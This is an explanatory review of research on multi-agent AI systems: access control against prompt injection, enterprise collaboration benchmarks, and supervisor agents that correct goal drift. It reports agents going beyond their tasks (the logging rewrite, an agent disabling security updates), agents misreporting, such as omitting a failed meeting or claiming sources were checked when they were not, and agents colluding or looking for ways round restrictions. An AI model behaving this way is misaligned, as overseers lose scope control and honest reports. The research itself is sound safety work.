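SEAgent, a system that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, examines the whole chain to stop text planted by an outsider from steering an agent into misusing its tools. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs every action and the agents cannot waive it.

SEAgent gives each tool five labels, which cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. It labels each agent as trusted or, if nobody has verified it, as unfiltered. During a run, SEAgent draws a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent looks for a path in the graph that matches one of its rules. The matching rule determines whether SEAgent denies the action,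 allows it or asks the user.

Suppose the firm installs a customer-chat agent from an outside supplier, and that agent asks the release agent to merge something. The path runs from the chat agent through the release agent to the merge tool. One published rule denies any path that begins at an unfiltered agent and ends at a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie in between. The rule blocks this merge, even though the release agent is normally allowed to perform it.

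SEAgent would let through the software agent's request for a premature merge, because it allows anything that no rule matches and the firm's own agent is presumably trusted. The firm could add a rule for paths from the software agent to the merge tool, but SEAgent's graph records that information flowed, not what it was, so a message that only reported test results would trigger the rule too. It would be better for the rule to ask a person than to deny the merge outright.

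The table gives SEAgent's main results against an agent or team without protection.

| Test | Measure | Unprotected | SEAgent | Rules active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 74 tools | Attacks that succeeded | 39.1% | 0% | Yes |
| API-Bank, one tool per task | Correct tool calls | 70.3% | 74.7% | Yes |
| API-Bank, two tools | Correct tool calls | 79.3% | 71.3% | Yes |
| API-Bank, three or more tools | Correct tool calls | 63.4% | 67.9% | Yes |
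| Travel planning, nine agents | Goals met | 72.0% | 74.2% | No |
| Mortgage advice, five agents | Goals met | 52.5% | 63.1% | No |

The attack success rate was also 0 per cent on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, compared with 7 to 80 per cent for the unprotected agent, depending on the category. Ji and colleagues wrote their rules for the same kinds of attack that the benchmarks contain, and people corrected the labels beforehand, which makes a perfect score less surprising. API-Bank produced only two false alarms. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

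The two bottom rows provide little evidence about access control in teams, because the tools in those tests were simulations and Ji and colleagues therefore skipped the labelling and switched off enforcement. The improvement most likely comes from SEAgent's separate memory component, which selects the parts of earlier exchanges that an agent sees. But in a version of API-Bank that used this component, correctness on two-tool tasks was 50.0 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the unprotected agent. The only evidence that SEAgent stops misuse between agents is a single worked case involving a smart lock. Nobody yet knows how often its rules would interrupt agents passing each other legitimate work, which is what the invoicing firm would most need to know.

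### A team without channels between agents

The confused deputy problem depends on one agent being able to ask another for something, which no agent can do in Sterling's design, Agentic Redux. Each agent can read only its own slice of the system's shared data and cannot change any of it. Instead, it sends a proposed change to a "meta-agent", which can read everything and is the only part of the system that can change anything. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by checking each proposal against a fixed list of conditions that must always hold. It records each decision in a log from which nothing is ever removed.

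This design also stops agents from jointly exceeding a limit when each acts within its own permissions. Sterling imagines a system with a budget of $100,000, in which one agent is allowed to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each payment is permitted, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000. Agents acting independently could make both payments, but if they have to propose them to the meta-agent, it will accept one and reject the other.

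Sterling proves that the conditions hold whatever the agents propose, and supplies working code for health-care billing and for the disclosure of security flaws. Because the proofs apply to the design and real software has bugs, Sterling still recommends a separate layer of guardrails. The design also enforces a condition even if it is badly written, and it doesn't completely isolate the agents. Once the meta-agent accepts a change, the new data appears in the slice of every agent that can see that part of the system, so a misleading note on a ticket could still influence whoever reads it next.

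This would make the invoicing firm's merge easy to control, with conditions such as "all tests have passed" and "a person has approved". It would suit the rest of the work less well. For example, the only way for a project-management agent to ask why its colleague is editing the logs would be to propose a change to a record that both can see.

### Permitted work that the business does not need

The logging rewrite passes every check so far. The software agent has a valid token, works on the right branch, and uses an editing tool it needs to fix the rounding. Its edits are easy to undo, so no one has to approve them, and it asks no other agent for help. By Ji and colleagues' definition, most of the edits are privilege escalations, because fixing the rounding doesn't require them. But SEAgent does not calculate *T<sub>q</sub>*, and Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when an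 outsider prompts them to.

The labels can't separate the detour from the fix either. Customers write some of the text in the firm's tickets, so the firm might label the ticket system as external and unfiltered. SEAgent's rule against acting on such text would then block edits to both the tax module and the logs. If the firm labels the tickets as trusted instead, the rule will allow both edits. They involve the same agent, tool and branch, and differ only in whether they help fix the penny error.

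The problem also arises outside software teams. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is tasked with keeping a system running as much as possible, and disables security updates because they require a restart. Somebody could take away its right to disable updates, but only once they had thought of it, as with a block on the logging folder. Giving the agent a token for each ticket, with a list of the files the fix will need, would have a similar weakness, since whoever wrote the list would be guessing at *T<sub>q</sub>*.

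In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed rules are the wrong tool for such decisions. They propose a separate reasoning engine that would base each decision on who is asking, in what setting and for what purpose. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst request the same financial report, and the engine gives the manager the details and the analyst an outline. The paper is a position paper without experiments. Such an engine could in principle assess whether a logging edit serves a rounding ticket, but part of it would be a learned model. Its refusals would be firm because software would enforce them, but their quality would depend on how well the model judged the work.

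Permissions do limit the damage from the detour. The half-finished logging library is on a branch, where a person can discard it, and no customer has received a wrong invoice because of it. But the agent has spent an hour on it, and the rounding is still wrong. To catch the detour after ten minutes, the firm needs someone or something to compare the edits with the ticket while the agent works.

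## How well do agents finish shared work when each may use only its own tools?

When a firm divides permissions among its agents, some jobs need more than one agent. The invoicing firm's software agent can't open a ticket for the logs, and its project-management agent can't edit code, so a job that needs both depends on one agent asking the other and giving it enough information. In EntCollabBench, a simulated company that works this way, individual agents usually did their own part correctly, but the best team completed only 62 per cent of its tasks.

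### A company of 11 agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced EntCollabBench in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*. Maliha and colleagues later used it as one of the benchmarks for testing ATC. The company in the benchmark has six departments. IT, engineering and shared services have two agents each, human resources and customer service have one each, and the approval centre has three, one each for finance, legal and procurement.

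Each agent can use only the systems its job requires. For example, the HR specialist has the HR system and the developer has the code repository. The eight agents outside the approval centre also share email, a calendar, a chat service and a document store, while the three inside it can only read documents. The surrounding program hides other departments' tools from each agent, and each system rejects calls that lack a valid token for the agent making them.

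An agent that needs something done in another department's system must call a delegation tool, which sends a message to one colleague and returns the reply. Each agent keeps its own memory, so the message must include anything the sender has learned that the colleague needs. The colleague can delegate in turn, up to a fixed depth of three.

The benchmark has 300 tasks. In 160 of them, the agents change business records. Another 40 are longer workflows of three subtasks each, and every subtask has its own instruction and starting agent. In 80 tasks, the approval specialists decide whether a request meets company policy, and the last 20 are chains of such approvals.

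Three language models score each run by comparing each agent's logged actions, and the resulting database changes, with a reference solution. A majority vote decides whether the agent passes. A subtask passes only if every agent involved passes, and a task passes only if all its subtasks pass. Once a subtask fails, the later ones count as failures too.

### One task from the first agent to the last

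One of the longer workflows sorts out how requests travel between HR and IT. It needs four agents:

1. The knowledge base specialist publishes an article called "New Hire Orientation" for internal use and gives it a new owner. It emails three colleagues about the change, then asks the IT service desk to continue.
2. The IT service desk agent marks an existing incident as in progress, assigns it to a particular person and group, and adds a note. It then asks the HR specialist to continue.
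3. The HR specialist updates an HR case, assigns it to a named employee and creates a checklist task under it. It can't open the customer service system, so it asks the customer support specialist to finish.
4. The customer support specialist raises a customer's case to high priority, assigns it, and records that the customer asked for the escalation.

When every agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the team passed the task but used 8.9 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The customer support specialist used 6.8 million of them, although it only had to update one case. Agents kept asking for context, rechecking finished work and summarising it. A team running on MiniMax-M2.7 used about 600,000 tokens on the same task and failed.

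### How often the teams succeeded

The table shows results for six of the 12 models that Yu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Workflow | Longer workflow: subtasks | Longer workflow: whole tasks | Approval | Approval chain: whole tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.25% | 78.33% | 50.00% | 78.75% | 25.00% | 62.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.50% | 70.00% | 45.00% | 80.00% | 30.00% | 57.33% |
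| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.50% | 69.17% | 50.00% | 78.75% | 35.00% | 52.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.88% | 63.33% | 45.00% | 63.75% | 35.00% | 47.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.62% | 41.67% | 5.00% | 67.50% | 30.00% | 42.33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.38% | 43.33% | 7.50% | 67.50% | 40.00% | 32.00% |

The best result on approval chains was 40 per cent, or eight of 20 tasks, so the ranking in that column means little. Stronger models have also appeared since the benchmark came out in May 2026.

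The three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also voted on their own work. The majority vote matched human annotators in 48 of 50 cases on Gemini's work and 49 of 50 on a Qwen model's, but Yu and colleagues report no such comparison for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Judges' leniency toward their own work can't explain the highest scores, because those went to DeepSeek models, which had no vote.

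Individual agents did much better than teams. On the single-stage tasks, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 88 per cent of the time on average. Much of the gap arises because a job with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If each of five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole job has a 59 per cent chance of success (0.9⁵).

Fewer teams completed the longer workflows partly because each subtask added another chance to fail, and partly because the last subtask was harder than the first two. Averaged over the models, 77.3 per cent of tasks had no failure after the first subtask, 61.4 per cent after the second and 24.5 per cent after the third. Teams that had not yet failed therefore passed the three subtasks about 77, 79 and 40 per cent of the time. If the last subtask had been as easy as the others, nearly half of the workflows would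 have succeeded instead of a quarter.

In the last subtask, an agent often has to email people, book a meeting and hand the remaining work to the knowledge base specialist, all using details from earlier subtasks. Approval chains instead lost most tasks at the second decision, where the share still intact fell from 61.4 to 30.1 per cent.

### Where the work breaks down

Yu and colleagues traced failures through individual runs, but they did not count how often each cause occurred across the benchmark.

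Some agents never delegated. In one run on a Qwen model, an agent responsible for meetings and email handled both correctly, then tried to update a knowledge article itself. It lacked the tools to do so and never passed the job to the specialist agent that had them. The permissions correctly blocked this role drift, but the article still needed updating.

Yu and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether agents can work out who is responsible for what. But the instructions name the colleague to ask in every workflow example they print, which makes the missing handovers more surprising. If the other instructions are similar, we can learn little about that ability from the results, and agents without such hints might do worse.

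Other agents delegated but left out essential information. One asked for a knowledge article without supplying its text, and when the specialist asked for the text, the run ended without an answer. Similarly, if the invoicing firm's software agent asked for "a ticket about the logs" without mentioning that the logs omit the unrounded amounts, the project-management agent would have no good way to judge the ticket's priority.

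An agent's position in the chain affects how capable it appears. The knowledge base specialist passed 64.4 per cent of the time in workflows it started, but only 34.4 per cent in those the HR specialist started. Its own work is fiddly, but many of its failures began when another agent gave it the wrong record, incomplete instructions or no instructions.

Timing also caused failures. A developer agent asked the testing agent to change a file on a branch that did not yet exist, then created the branch but didn't repeat the request. The standing instructions may have contributed, since they forbid an agent whose colleague reports an error from asking again unless it can supply information that would resolve the problem. A new branch arguably meets that condition, but an agent could easily read the rule as an order to drop the request.

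Many failures came from a wrong value in a tool call. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to book a meeting on "Alice's primary calendar". It used her email address as the calendar's identifier, and the system replied that no such calendar existed. The correct identifier, "alice-primary", does not appear in the printed instruction, so the agent needed to look it up. Instead, it went on to the next job and left the meeting out of its final summary, so anyone relying on the summary would have thought the work was complete.

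In another task, an instruction mentioned two people and asked for an incident with "the former" as the caller. GPT-5.4 searched for a user named "Former Former", found nobody and stopped, so the team failed all three subtasks. The standing instructions again made the problem worse, because they tell agents not to ask the user for information and to stop if a mandatory field is missing.

The most damaging mistake was to create a new record after failing to find the right one. One task was to update incident INC_051. The agent used a search tool that expected a different kind of number, found nothing, and created a new incident, INC_101. The other agents then sent the emails, updated the HR case and linked the knowledge article, all based on the new incident. The records were consistent, but no agent had updated INC_051. Permissions did not prevent the mistake, because an agent that may update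 incidents will often need to create them too.

### What separation itself costs

A single agent with every tool might also have misread "the former". The main results and appendices of EntCollabBench include no such agent, so they can't show how many failures came from dividing the tools. Maliha and colleagues tested a single agent, but their results don't answer this either, because they used different roles and don't make clear whether the agent had every tool.

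*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much dividing the tools hurts performance. It gives the same tasks, mostly software repairs, to one agent with full access and to a team of three. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit the code. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief and what the planner passes on. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. Operating-system permissions enforce these limits.

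On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team scored an average of 0.5 points more than the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team was 15.7 points ahead on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, but between 6.8 and 10.1 points behind on the three fifths where it did best. Sorting the tasks by the single agent's score exaggerates this pattern, because tasks where that agent was just unlucky land in the bottom group and inflate the team's lead there. Still, a firm has little reason to split up work that one agent already does well, unless it wants the separation for safety.

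The team's average score was 5.5 points higher without the verifier, which would put a planner and an executor about six points ahead of the single agent. Giving the requirements to one agent and the editing to another therefore did not seem to hold the team back.

The agents lost information as they passed the work on. The planners' messages contained 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but the executors' tool calls and results contained only 24 per cent. The second figure is a minimum, because an executor can satisfy a requirement without repeating its wording.

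Kim and colleagues also compared enforced permissions with roles that existed only in the prompts. Over 400 runs, the pass rates did not differ significantly. With enforcement, however, verifiers' attempts to edit the code fell from 256 to 72, while instances of executors doing the planning rose from 261 to 416. The limits may have encouraged executors to plan, perhaps because an executor that can't read the requirements has to guess what they are.

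Dividing the tools can also reduce how much text each agent has to read. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a single agent used 4,404 tokens on an easy lookup when it had 15 tools and 51,330 when it had 225, because every request included every tool's description. A coordinator with specialists, each with about 15 tools, mostly used between 6,500 and 7,500. However, that job involved only one handover. Several handovers can quickly use up the saving, as in the HR workflow, which used 8.9 million tokens.

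TeamBench divides reading, editing and approving among agents, while a company like the one in EntCollabBench divides access to its business systems. No one has measured how much dividing access to business systems reduces agents' performance on shared work.

### When agents also hold private information

Agents in the same company can at least share what they know. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents' interests matched in some scenarios and partly or wholly conflicted in others.

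Each agent ran in its own container with private documents, credentials and instructions. It could look up other agents in a directory and message them, but it couldn't open their files. Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged log events automatically, grouped recurring problems and had people check the most important ones. They identified 20 failures in four categories.

| Category | Failures |
|---|---|
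| Discovery and delegation | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; contacting it only when the task names what it holds; wrongly concluding that one lacks an ability; asking for help but not using the answer; changing or dropping a condition when passing work on |
| Shared records | Asking another agent to analyse material that only the asker has; filing the work before a reply arrives; calling a document unavailable without asking the agent that has it; filing records that disagree with the other party's; leaving a record that nobody can trace to the instruction behind it |
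| Verification | Never going back to the source to test a claim; treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence; noticing a contradiction but doing nothing about it; holding all the facts of a contradiction without drawing the conclusion |
| Conduct | Claiming to have done something that one has not; revealing private information; following a private instruction against the evidence; colluding; looking for a way round a restriction; acting on an approval that is not in force |

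Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that their claims concern which failures occur, not how often, and they give only scattered counts. For example, 73 of 175 valid contracts left both sides with less combined value than they could have had. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent in OpenAI's Codex sent no messages in 46 runs. Whether a lead agent contacted the others depended heavily on whether the task named the documents they held, which is another reason to suspect that EntCollabBench's explicit instructions made delegation easier.

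In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) report how often failures occurred in debates where agents discuss a question and try to agree on an answer. Of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 94.9 per cent included a failure to correct an earlier mistake. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. These agents weren't dividing a job among separate sets of tools, so the percentages don't apply to a company like EntCollabBench's.

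The verification failures matter most for a firm that wants one agent to oversee another. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one scenario, the agents had to find the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, which the models could not know from training. In one run, only one agent had access to the web. Its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, so the agent told the others that it could not look anything up. It never tried the command line, which would have worked, and the team scored zero.

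In another run, a coordinator relied on its colleagues' quotations from match reports and filed the answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", though it had not opened any of the four. The answer was right, but nothing would have alerted the coordinator if a colleague had made up a quotation. Dividing the tools makes relying on unchecked quotations harder to avoid, because an agent that can't open a source has to depend on another agent's account of it.

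Agents did check one another's work when the procedure required it. In a scenario about releasing a trained model, one agent had to compare another agent's file with a reference. It rejected the first version because the numbers differed by as much as 13.77, and approved the release only after two later rounds showed no difference. The invoicing firm could likewise require its project-management agent to open the test results before closing a ticket. Otherwise, the only evidence anyone consults might be the software agent's message that "all tests pass".

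## How does a supervising agent decide when and how to step in?

If the project-management agent checks the test results before closing the rounding ticket, it will see that the tax is still £6.03. By then, the software agent has spent an hour on the logging library. To save most of that hour, the project-management agent has to check partway through and judge from unfinished work whether to interrupt.

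### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. In one of their examples, a coding agent first edits the files it is supposed to change, then gradually extends its edits to forbidden directories. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term more narrowly, for cases in which a temporary subgoal replaces the overall goal, as in the logging rewrite.

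Drift is hard to spot because each step can look reasonable. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a search agent has to identify an actress and then use her name to answer a question. Its first search finds her, but it then runs three more searches on the same film, none of which produces an error.

Arike and colleagues tested for drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. An agent had to reduce emissions, for example, while receiving news articles and emails that favored profit. All four models drifted to some extent. In a version closer to the logging detour, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then switch back. It drifted more when it had spent longer on the other goal.

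Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models under the same outside pressure. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Some models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they already held. The invoicing firm might therefore gain little by handing the software agent's whole history to a better model, and starting afresh from the ticket could work better.

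### Before, after or during the work

The firm could ask for a plan before any work starts: reproduce the faulty invoice, find where the rounding happens, change it, and run the tests. This takes little effort and gives a supervisor something to compare the work with. However, the plan can't account for facts nobody knows yet, such as the missing amounts in the logs, and the agent may depart from it.

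A check at the end of the work comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. An overly strict checker can also reject work that already meets the goal, which is called over-rejection. Supervision during the work can stop a detour early, but it may also interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

Shen and colleagues compared all three on questions that require searching Wikipedia. The search agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, acted as its planner, final checker or supervisor. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. Without help, the search agent averaged 42.7 over seven benchmarks and took 6.4 turns per question.

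| Help given | Change in score, untrained | Change in score, trained | Turns per question, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan beforehand | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| Check at the end | −1.1 | +2.2 | 6.8 |
| Supervision during the work | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.2 |

Supervision had the largest effect and was the only kind of help that didn't lengthen the work. A firm can use more than one kind, though, and a supervisor that has a plan may recognise a detour more easily.

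### What the supervisor sees and may do

A supervisor can see every step of a run or only the handovers between agents. Handovers are much less to read, but on the rounding ticket there may be none until the software agent delivers its code. The project-management agent needs to see the individual tool calls to notice a dozen edits to the logging library.

A supervising agent also needs a rule for when to check. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a program that checks after a tool has run but before the agent receives the result, and again after the agent has written a reply but before the program accepts it. After tool calls, it averages the recent scores so that a single exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. This suits the logging case, where the agent can sensibly open the library once but should not rewrite it.

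After reviewing an agent's work, the supervisor may let it pass, advise the agent, return the work for another attempt or halt the run. If the supervisor is wrong, advice does the least damage, while a halt stops useful work.

SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built to reduce the cost of agent teams, makes these choices with a mixture of fixed rules and a language model. The rules look for an explicit error, inefficient behaviour such as paging down a document again and again, and very long tool outputs. No language model runs until a rule matches. The supervising model then reads the overall task, the agent's own task and its recent actions, and chooses from the responses that the situation allows:

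- For an error, it can give guidance, correct the tool's output or call another agent to verify the facts.
- For inefficient behaviour, it can give guidance or approve the behaviour, because repetition is sometimes the best way forward.
- For a long output, it can only replace the text with a cleaned version.

On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, SupervisorAgent reduced the average number of tokens per task from about 528,000 to 371,000, including the tokens it used itself. Accuracy stayed at 50.91 per cent. The saving fell from 30 to 16 per cent when SupervisorAgent did not clean long outputs. Lin and colleagues found that cleaning could remove too much, because agents use page structure and signs of missing text to decide where to look next.

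The logging rewrite would probably not trigger these rules, because the edits differ from one another and the code runs without errors. If a test printed a very long log, SupervisorAgent would step in, but only to shorten the log. Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the rules with a filter that learns when to call the supervisor.

### When an interruption is worth making

A filter that predicts failure well can still make an agent less successful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model that, given one failing and one successful example, rated the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time. When it warned of failure, they either undid the agent's last action or added a caution to the agent's context. On a set of multi-step questions, these interventions lowered the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 to about 38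 per cent.

The interruptions had spoiled runs that would have succeeded. If *p* is the agent's failure rate without supervision, *r* the share of failing runs that supervision rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils, then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

and supervision helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). Suppose the software agent fails on 20 per cent of tickets, and the project-management agent rescues half of those but spoils a tenth of the others. The firm gains 10 percentage points and loses 8. If the software agent's failure rate fell below 17 per cent, the same supervisor would do more harm than good.

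Vasudev and colleagues could not fix the result by changing the level of predicted risk that triggered an intervention. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, so they recommend waiting until later. They also recommend trying a supervisor on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying it. Their interventions were crude, and specific advice might spoil fewer runs. They calculated that, with perfect judgement, interrupting only the runs that would fail would add 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and choosing the better result would add 7 to 11. The invoicing firm could run a ticket like this one twice, because the tests show which version gets the tax right.

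An agent may also correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps, although one recovery took 78 steps. The recovery rate was 55 per cent in one set of tasks and 33 per cent in the other. These recoveries are a reason to wait briefly before interrupting, but the study tested no interventions, so it doesn't show how long a supervisor should wait.

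Without specific training, models tend to step in early and often. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one model solved a problem while another read its reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once. The watching models stepped in in 90 per cent of cases, on average after reading 18 per cent of the text. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98 per cent of the attempts that would have been correct. People given some of the same problems stepped in later and less often. This was a tutoring exercise with a simulated student, so the percentages won't carry over to a software team, but the tendency to step in early and often may.

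A supervising agent that correctly predicts failure still has to decide what to do. A message can help if the software agent is stuck because it has overlooked a file, but not if the ticket depends on customer data that the firm has lost. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed simulated household tasks to the same moment to compare continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and quitting in 48 per cent.

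They then trained the system to predict how well an intervention would turn out, rather than whether the agent would fail. The average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09 on their scale. In a live trial with 300 new tasks and GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35 per cent of tasks and completed 45 per cent. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over 48 per cent and completed 37 per cent.

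### The steering agent

Shen and colleagues' supervisor, which they call a steering agent, also learns from the effects of its interventions. It uses the same language model to make a quick judgement after every new step and to reason more slowly when it intervenes.

When the model supervises a single agent, it is given the question, everything the agent has done and the number of turns left. When it supervises a team, it is given the task, the team's structure, the handovers so far and the one now waiting for delivery.

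For a quick judgement, the program asks the model whether the agent's next action will strongly influence the final result. The model only has to answer "yes" or "no", and the program reads the probability of each word. If "yes" is four times as probable as "no", the *steering priority* is 4/5, or 0.8. This takes about 0.3 seconds.

**The threshold.** The program then draws at random whether to intervene, with a probability that depends on the priority *v* and an adjustable threshold *τ*:

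*P*(intervene) = σ(logit *v* − logit *τ*)

The logit function converts a probability to the logarithm of its odds, and σ reverses the conversion. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so the odds of an intervention are the odds of the priority divided by the odds of the threshold. A priority of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, which has odds of 1 to 1, the odds of an intervention are 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance. Raising the threshold to 0.9, which has odds of 9 to 1, lowers the odds of an intervention to 4 to 9, or a 31 per cent chance.

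Suppose the priority is 0.1 while the software agent reads the tax module and rises to 0.8 when it starts to edit the logging library. The threshold then has these effects:

| Threshold | Chance at each ordinary step | Chance at each logging edit | Chance of stepping in at least once in five logging edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 31% | 84% |

With the lower threshold, the supervisor will probably react to the first logging edit, but it will also interrupt ordinary work about once every ten steps. With the higher threshold, it will almost never interrupt ordinary work and will still probably catch the detour within five edits. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proposes a more formal way to make this tradeoff, in which the operator sets an error budget that balances false interventions against missed ones.

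If the draw selects an intervention, the same model reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note of one to three sentences. On the rounding ticket, it might write, "You know that the logs omit the unrounded amounts. Print them for this one invoice and return to the tax module." The agent sees the note for its next action only, so it could follow the note once and then go back to the logs. In a team, the model can instead reject a handover and return it to the sender with reasons.

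The model cannot use this longer reasoning to decide that nothing is wrong. Its instructions state that it has already decided to intervene, and every permitted response is an intervention. The 80 per cent chance of a closer look is therefore an 80 per cent chance of a note or, in a team, a note or a rejection. The steering agent also cannot halt a run.

### Learning from steered and unsteered runs

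To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues stop a run partway through and let it continue twice from that point without a note. The supervisor then writes four different notes for the same point, and the run continues twice with each. Comparing these continuations shows what difference each note makes. The search agent stays unchanged throughout. With up to six such points per question, one question can need 60 continuations.

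The two invented moments below show what the supervisor learns. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Moment | Score without a note | Scores with four different notes | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is stuck | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The agent is doing well | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3 |

For the quick judgement, the model learns to rank moments by the last column, which does not show whether the notes helped or hurt, so these two moments receive the same priority. The priority measures how much depends on the next action, and it can be high even when the agent is on course.

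The model learns which notes to write by comparing each note's score with the average of all five scores in the row. When the agent is stuck, that average is 0.44, so training makes the notes that led to 0.8 and 0.6 more likely and the note that led to 0.4 less likely, even though that note was better than none. When the agent is doing well, the average is 0.66 and training discourages all four notes. The supervisor could still learn to step in at moments when it mostly does harm. This danger should shrink as its notes improve, but a priority that counted only improvements, closer to the measure used by Zhang and colleagues, would address it directly.

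### What the trials found

With a single search agent, the untrained supervisor raised the average score by 1.84 points. After training, it raised the score by 6.66 points, intervened an average of 0.93 times per question, and gave the best result on all seven benchmarks. Training the model only to imitate notes that had worked gave a gain of 1.37 points, so learning from notes that failed also seems to have mattered. The trained supervisor also raised the scores of search agents running on three models it had never supervised, by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

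Shen and colleagues then tried a team consisting of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. The supervisor saw only the handovers. Without supervision, the team scored 42.49 and took 9.2 turns per question.

| When the supervisor stepped in | Untrained: change in score | Untrained: turns | Trained: change in score | Trained: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a rate of about a quarter of turns | −1.04 | 13.5 | +3.90 | 10.4 |
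| At every handover | −7.14 | 24.1 | +5.34 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the team perform worse, and more supervision made it worse still. The trained supervisor raised the team's score by 5.34 points but intervened six times per question, while the single agent gained 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per question. Nearly all of the team's gain came from two of the seven benchmarks, both made up of multi-step questions. One of them has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as the others, which have 1,000 each. On two of the three benchmarks with simpler questions, the supervised team did worse than the unsupervised one.

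The team did no better than the single agent. Without supervision, they scored about the same, and with trained supervision, the team scored 47.83 and the single agent 49.36. A firm with similar work might do better to supervise one agent than to add four more.

Shen and colleagues also report a gain of 17.11 points for the single agent at the highest intervention frequency they tried. They used the same trained supervisor and changed only the threshold. At that frequency, the supervisor comes close to doing the job itself, because it runs on a stronger model and its instructions require it to name the exact search to run next. Shen and colleagues report no test of the stronger model searching alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting drift. At 30 seconds a note, six notes would also add three minutes to a question.

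### From search questions to business work

All of these questions have reference answers, so a program can score every continuation and the supervisor can learn which notes help. Shen and colleagues also tested the supervisor, without further training, on three harder sets of search questions that had reference answers too. Average accuracy rose by ten points on one set and seven on another, and did not change on the third.

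Part of the rounding ticket is just as easy to score, because a test can check whether the tax is £6.02. The firm could replay old tickets in a sandbox and train a supervisor on the test results. But a supervisor trained this way would learn to get tickets finished and would treat the logging rewrite as a mistake whenever it delayed the fix. If the next three tickets also depend on unrounded amounts, the rewrite might still be the best use of the hour.

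Test results don't contain that information. The project-management agent could get it only from a stated goal and a view of the other tickets. For example, the firm might write that customer-facing errors come first and that any other work needs its own ticket. The agent could then check the dozen logging edits against that rule. Its decision would be only as good as the rule, and the steering trials did not test judgements of this kind.

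## Does a manager agent keep another agent on the work that matters?

A rule such as "customer-facing errors come first" helps only if something applies it during the work. The invoicing firm could give this job to its project-management agent by making it a full manager agent, which sets targets and decides on requests. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what happened when the company used a manager agent in a real but very small business.

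### An AI chief executive

The business was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that sold food, drinks and whatever else staff requested. In the first phase of the experiment, an agent called Claudius ran the shop alone and lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts and free items, and into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

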